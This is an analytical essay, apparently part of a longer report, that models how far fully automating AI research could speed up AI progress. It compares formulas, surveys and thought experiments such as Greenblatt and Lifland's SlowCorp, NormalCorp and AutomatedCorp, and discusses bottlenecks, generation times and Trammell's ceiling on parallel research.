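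On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Its policy allows either basis. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and a company could make it with a serial gain of 3 today if it expected 6 next year, or with a gain of 5 today if it expected no further increase.

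## Applying the conversion to fully automated research

Once AI can do every research task, a company could run hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, each thinking dozens of times as fast as a person. The conversion formula still gives a research speed for such a company, but its exponents come from human teams and small groups of agents, and nobody has observed whether they hold at this scale.

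### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

Davidson and Houlden of Forethought take full automation to mean that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much labour with the same experiment compute. The table uses their λ of 0.6 and labour exponent of 0.5.

| Change | Serial labour | Research speed |
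|---|---|---|
| 30 times as many researchers | 30^0.6 = 7.7 | 30^0.3 = 2.8 |
| Researchers think 30 times as fast | 30 | 30^0.5 = 5.5 |
| Both | 231 | 15 |

Making the copies 30 times as fast would speed up research about twice as much as having 30 times as many of them. To speed up research 5.5-fold through headcount alone, the company would need about 290 copies for every person it replaced. A 900-fold increase in labour would make research 7.7 times as fast if it came entirely from extra copies and 30 times as fast if it came entirely from speed, so the total increase in labour isn't enough to predict the speedup.

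The figure of 15 depends heavily on both exponents. The next table varies λ over the range suggested earlier for AI coders, and the exponent on serial labour over the range that Greenblatt considers plausible.

| λ | Speedup with a labour exponent of 0.3 | Speedup with 0.5 | Speedup with 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 22 |
| 0.6 | 5.1 | 15 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 6.3 | 21 | 73 |

The labour exponent, which reflects how much a shortage of chips holds research back, matters more than λ here because λ doesn't apply to the gain from faster thinking. If the whole factor of 900 came from copies running at human speed, increasing λ from 0.3 to 0.8 would raise the middle column's speedup from 2.8 to 15. The AI Futures formula with the illustrative cap of 15 gives a speedup of only about 4 for the original 30-by-30 case.

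Davidson and Houlden also collected estimates that don't use this formula. In a survey, five AI researchers thought that automation on this scale would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with a geometric mean of 5. When the same people estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and more use of small experiments, the mean was 14. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of all progress to software, so they double both figures to get software progress speedups of 10 and 28.

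*AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, gives another estimate. Its survey asked AI researchers how much slower their work would go with a tenth of the compute, and they answered about 40%. With some further assumptions, this gives a speedup of 21. A 40% slowdown implies an exponent on compute of about 0.22, half of Greenblatt's 0.45, which would imply a 65% slowdown. *AI 2027* also adds up specific gains and gets a speedup of 5 for AI that matches the best human coders and 417 for AI that matches the best researchers. Most of the range from 5 to 417 therefore comes from how skilled the AI is. The 30-by-30 calculation leaves this out because it assumes the copies are only as capable as the people they replace.

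Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8, for their own forecast. They went below 15 partly because weaker AI systems will already have made many of the easier improvements by the time automation is complete. That adjustment allows for ideas getting harder to find, so it doesn't conflict with using 15 as the gain in research effort.

### The three imaginary companies

Greenblatt and Lifland address the same question without a formula for research speed. They describe three companies: one much like a future leading AI company, a slowed-down version of it, and an automated version.

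| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at the median of a leading AI company | The usual mix after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| Chips (Nvidia H100s) | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

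The 50 years stand for one calendar year in which AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, and SlowCorp's week stands for a year in which everyone is 50 times slower. The number of chips changes so that each company can do the same total computing.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieves. AutomatedCorp has the same 50-fold advantage in time over NormalCorp that NormalCorp has over SlowCorp, and a larger advantage in staff. By symmetry, it should make algorithmic progress at least about 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is around 20 times. People who think that SlowCorp would be crippled but that AutomatedCorp would gain little need to explain why the benefits of extra labour would end at about the level companies have now.

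The conversion formula gives a similar answer. With Greenblatt and Lifland's λ of 0.7 up to 4,000 staff and 0.3 above that, serial labour rises by a factor of 50 × 5^0.7, or 154, from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, and by 50 × 50^0.3, or 162, from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. With Greenblatt's later exponent of 0.55, each step makes research about 16 times as fast, before counting any difference in the quality of the staff. An exponent of 0.3 would make it about 4.6 times as fast, and 0.7 about 35 times. Both 20 and 0.55 are Greenblatt's judgements, so the agreement shows only that his judgements are consistent. He also trusts the formula only up to a 30-fold increase, and the increase here is about 160-fold.

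Most of the gain comes from speed. AutomatedCorp uses a fifth of its computing to run its researchers. In ordinary calendar time, that is 2 million of NormalCorp's 10 million chips, or ten for each of the 200,000 fast copies. The same chips could instead run 10 million copies at human speed, assuming slower copies need just as much computing per unit of work. Those copies would do the same total work, but at a λ of 0.3 they would raise serial labour only 10.5-fold, and research would go 3.6 times as fast instead of 16 times.

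### Objections to the symmetry

One commenter on the post expected a speedup closer to 10 than 20, because a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. Greenblatt replied that even at his harsh λ of 0.4, 50 times the staff is as useful as about 5 times the speed, and that these researchers are also 50 times as fast and more capable. Even if the extra copies contributed nothing, a 50-fold gain in speed would make research 8.6 times as fast in Greenblatt's formula, so a sceptic who expects a small speedup has to argue that speed itself doesn't help much.

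Some objections are about whether SlowCorp is a fair mirror image. People take time to start a project and to switch between tasks, so they may do more than 50 times as much in a year as in a week. Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks to make up for this. For the same reason, 50 years might be more than 50 times as useful as one, but Greenblatt expects the effect to be larger between a week and a year.

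The quality of the staff isn't quite symmetrical either. If a few outstanding people make most of the important discoveries, SlowCorp suffers badly from losing them, while AutomatedCorp may gain less from having 200,000 researchers of that standard instead of a few hundred. To make the comparison fully symmetrical, AutomatedCorp would need some researchers better than any human. Greenblatt and Lifland left such researchers out because they thought including them would make the comparison harder to imagine.

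A company may also have chosen a good balance between labour and chips. A farm with a good balance of land and water would grow far less wheat with a hundredth of the water, but hardly more with a hundred times as much. Greenblatt doubts that AI companies are at such a balance. The computing power available for research rose more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years before he wrote, and extra labour remained useful throughout. Companies also can't simply pay people to think faster, so they have never been able to choose the best speed.

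A reader answered that the number of experiments near the size of the leading models had not risen in the same way, and that these might be the real bottleneck. Greenblatt suggested that AutomatedCorp could get round this by aiming for a smaller model. If it used a thousandth of the computing power for its main training run, it could do many experiments close to full size. It would give up a bit over four years of algorithmic progress, which it could recover in about ten weeks at 20 times the normal speed. This would work only if researchers could learn what they need to know from small models. The reader doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have allowed anyone to develop reasoning models.

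Another reader's objection, which is harder to answer, is that the trouble people imagine for SlowCorp is partly the shock of a sudden change. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and can't finish an ordinary large training run within its week. Its staff would flounder at first because their methods suit a company with far fewer chips per person. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated more of its routine searches and found ways to train models in a day. AutomatedCorp would have plenty of time to adapt, but adapting easily wouldn't help it as much as the shock hurts SlowCorp. The objection weakens the estimate of at least 10, although the reader couldn't say by how much.

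Greenblatt answers the view that present companies are near a limit by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people. The aliens' normal company would resemble SlowCorp, and their automated company would resemble NormalCorp. If NormalCorp really is far ahead of SlowCorp, the aliens would be wrong to conclude that faster researchers would hardly help them. People could be making the same mistake unless they have specific evidence that returns fall off just above human speed.

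Waiting for chips could be evidence of that kind, but the comparison leaves it out. AutomatedCorp could nominally spend five of its 50 years on a training run with 50,000 chips. Those five years would last only a tenth of a calendar year, so the run would actually need 2.5 million chips in parallel. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difference, and any trouble SlowCorp would have dividing its training runs among so many chips. How much such fast researchers would lose by waiting depends on how many of their experiments must run in sequence.

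### A project with a minimum duration

A power law and Amdahl's law give very different results at AutomatedCorp's size. Under Amdahl's law, if 99% of a job can be divided, 4,000 workers do it 98 times as fast as one worker, and 200,000 do it only 100 times as fast. Moving from NormalCorp's headcount to AutomatedCorp's would raise output by about 2%, whereas under a power law with a λ of 0.3, serial labour would more than triple.

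Full automation does remove one kind of ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most research capacity a company can have with unlimited AI labour while people still do some of the tasks:

maximum capacity = human labour / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here f is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ, which is below 1, measures how well labour on one task can replace labour on another. At σ = 0 the formula reduces to METR's simpler model, 1/(1 − f). In the earlier example from the AI Futures Model, AI did half the coding tasks and ρ was −2, which is equivalent to a σ of 1/3. The maximum in that case is 2.83, so even unlimited AI labour could barely improve on the company's existing 2.74. As f approaches 1, the maximum rises without limit because tasks no longer have to wait for a person, though some still have to wait for other tasks.

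*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) argues that money does less to speed up a crash programme to build advanced AI when the problems have to be solved in order, and that any problem that inherently takes a long time limits the speed of the whole programme.

In a small project that illustrates the effect, researchers first spend five days building a test program. They then try 20 separate ideas, each requiring four days of work by one person and a one-day experiment on the chips. Finally, someone spends five days combining the best ideas and tests the combination in a nine-day training run. The company has enough chips to run all the experiments at once, and nobody loses time on meetings.

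| Team | Days to finish | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher | 100 | 1 |
| 20 researchers | 24 | 4.2 |
| 200 researchers | 24 | 4.2 |
| 1 researcher at 20 times the speed | 14.5 | 6.9 |
| 20 researchers at 20 times the speed | 10.7 | 9.3 |

The longest chain of dependent steps consists of 14 days of work and 10 days of running time. Twenty researchers can try all the ideas at once, but they still have to complete that chain, and another 180 researchers would have nothing useful to do. Faster researchers would shorten the 14 days of work, but only faster chips or a different plan could shorten the running time. More or faster researchers could therefore make this project at most ten times as fast.

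Between one and 20 researchers, λ is 0.48, which looks ordinary. Someone with data only from teams of up to 20 could not tell that this value is wrong for a team of 200. If they used it anyway, they would expect 200 researchers to finish in eight days, a third of the time actually needed.

Real projects are more flexible. A team could start combining promising ideas before it had tested them all, train several combinations at once, or settle for a shorter final run. It could also use the spare 180 people on other projects. A commenter on Greenblatt and Lifland's post suggested studying models of this kind, since people seemed to have opposite intuitions about whether research is a long series of dependent steps or many separate lines of work. Greenblatt doubted that such models would add much to the evidence from how AI companies already divide their research and from what economists usually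 find. Both kinds of evidence come from human-scale teams, though, so they can't rule out a limit that appears only with 200,000 researchers.

### How quickly one generation of AI can follow another

The same issue arises on a larger scale when AI researchers build their successors, because each generation has to exist before it can start building the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such cycle the "generation time" and argues that forecasters have neglected it.

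Ord uses an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years the speed is infinite. Nobody expects this literally, but the example shows how a feedback loop can produce runaway growth.

If no doubling can take less than six months, the same researchers have made computers only 16 times as fast after four years and 64 times as fast after five. Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains both continue and add up without limit. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on meet the first condition because they add up to 2, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit.

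This affects how well extra copies can substitute for speed. Extra copies can make each generation a bigger improvement on the last, mostly by trying more ideas, but a company needs faster thinking, faster chips or shorter training runs to shorten the time between generations. Growth could still be fast with a minimum generation time, because each generation could be a far bigger advance than the one before. Ord regards faster-than-exponential growth that never becomes infinite as the default outcome of such a loop.

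How much the time limit matters depends largely on retraining, since a company can't use many improvements until it has trained a new model with them. In one version of their model, Davidson and Houlden of Forethought let the company use some of its software gains to shorten training. If better software halves the computing a model needs, the company can train an equally good model in half the time, instead of a better one in the same time. They assume that training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. Including retraining hardly changed their results. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it.

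Ord would expect that strategy to stop working eventually, because training time should reach a minimum. Davidson and Houlden's result is therefore reassuring about the early part of a period of rapid progress, when training runs still take weeks, but much less so about a later part, when they would have to take hours.

### Trammell's ceiling on useful research

Trammell builds the limit into the research equation. Standard growth models allow for crowding, but they still imply that enough researchers could make technology advance arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, usually over several rounds.

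Trammell therefore adds a factor called parallelisation technology, which covers everything that helps a research organisation divide work, carry it out at the same time and put the results together. A good simulator of the factory would count, because engineers could test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates a team of AI agents. The amount of research that actually contributes to progress is then

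useful research input = the lesser of raw research input and parallelisation technology

Research behaves as in the standard models until the number of researchers reaches the ceiling. Beyond that, extra researchers add nothing until somebody improves the technology for using them. A company can't remove the ceiling by buying enough chips to try everything at once. Even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, so researchers have to choose what to try and learn from the results.

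In the 30-by-30 example, suppose a company could use at most ten times its present number of researchers. Thirty copies per person would be no more useful than ten, and would make research 2.0 times as fast instead of 2.8. With the 5.5-fold gain from faster thinking, the total speedup would be 11 instead of 15. If the company instead ran 900 copies per person at human speed, the ceiling would cut the speedup from 7.7 to 2.0. This calculation applies the ceiling only to headcount because Trammell's argument is about the number of researchers. The running time of experiments separately limits the gain from faster thinking.

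The ceiling can rise, and what happens in the long run depends on how quickly it does so. Trammell describes three outcomes:

- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as useful research input would otherwise grow, the conventional forecast is unaffected.
- If it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates explosively, though more slowly.
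- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth doesn't keep accelerating.

Davidson and Houlden's equation can give a rough idea of the margins. Each doubling of software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but also makes the next improvement harder to find. With their median values, and if m is the factor by which the number of researchers the company can use rises with each doubling, then

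time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^0.25 / m^0.3

The numerator represents ideas getting harder to find, and the denominator represents the extra researchers. The table leaves out the eventual limits on software, which would slow progress in every row.

| Outcome | Rise in usable researchers per doubling of software (m) | Length of a doubling after 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
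| The ceiling keeps up with the supply | 2 | 50% of the first |
| The ceiling lags, but progress still accelerates | 1.87 | 76% of the first |
| Progress stays exponential | 1.78 | Same as the first |

With these values, a small lag is enough to stop progress from accelerating. If the ceiling didn't rise at all, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last. But the margin would be much wider if the difficulty of finding ideas rose more slowly. At the favourable end of Davidson and Houlden's range, the exponent of 0.25 becomes about 0.08, and progress accelerates as long as m is above 1.21.

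A lower λ would also reduce the exponent of 0.3, but its effect would differ from a ceiling's because Davidson and Houlden estimate the strength of the feedback from history. They compare how often software doubled with how often the number of researchers did. If λ is lower than they think, the same history implies that ideas get harder to find more slowly, and the two changes cancel. History can't correct for a ceiling in this way. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers, rather than of ways to use them, has usually held back technology. If so, the historical data come from below the ceiling and contain little information about where it is.

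Trammell doesn't claim that the ceiling will delay an intelligence explosion, and notes that researchers have barely studied it. The ceiling may jump when AI copies replace people, and AI could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of copies, for instance by becoming more intelligent or developing better research taste. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It argues that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential because loss and repetition grow as companies add agents and compute. λ would then fall with size, but the essay gives no estimate.

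By contrast, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. In their simulation, full automation of software research, together with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity (growth without limit in a finite time) within six years. This result concerns bottlenecks that disappear as AI takes over more tasks, so it doesn't rule out Trammell's ceiling, which can remain after AI has taken over all of them.

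### Allowing for delays that nobody has modelled

In a note on the economics of AI that improves AI, METR (2026) lists several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data, training compute and experiments. Its researchers don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A forecaster in that position can either trust the formulas or allow for delays that the formulas leave out.

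Brendan, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, made such an allowance in its 2026 update. The project's model simulates many possible futures and records the time between the Automated Coder and what the project calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Brendan was concerned that real AI research has many more steps than the model, and that some may have to happen in sequence. Each simulation therefore has a 25% chance of setting a six-month minimum for this period.

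The concern has some basis in experience. Until recently, the project's model left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI with new algorithms, and adding it made very fast transitions less likely. Brendan suspects there could be similar omissions that nobody has thought of yet. The size of the allowance is still a judgement, because no data support either six months or 25%.

The minimum affects only simulations in which the transition takes less than six months, and it raises a quarter of those to six months. Simulated transitions of two months would therefore average three, and a 20% chance of a transition in under six months would fall to 15%. Brendan also shortened some of the slowest simulations to allow for AI speeding up the design and production of chips, which the model leaves out too.
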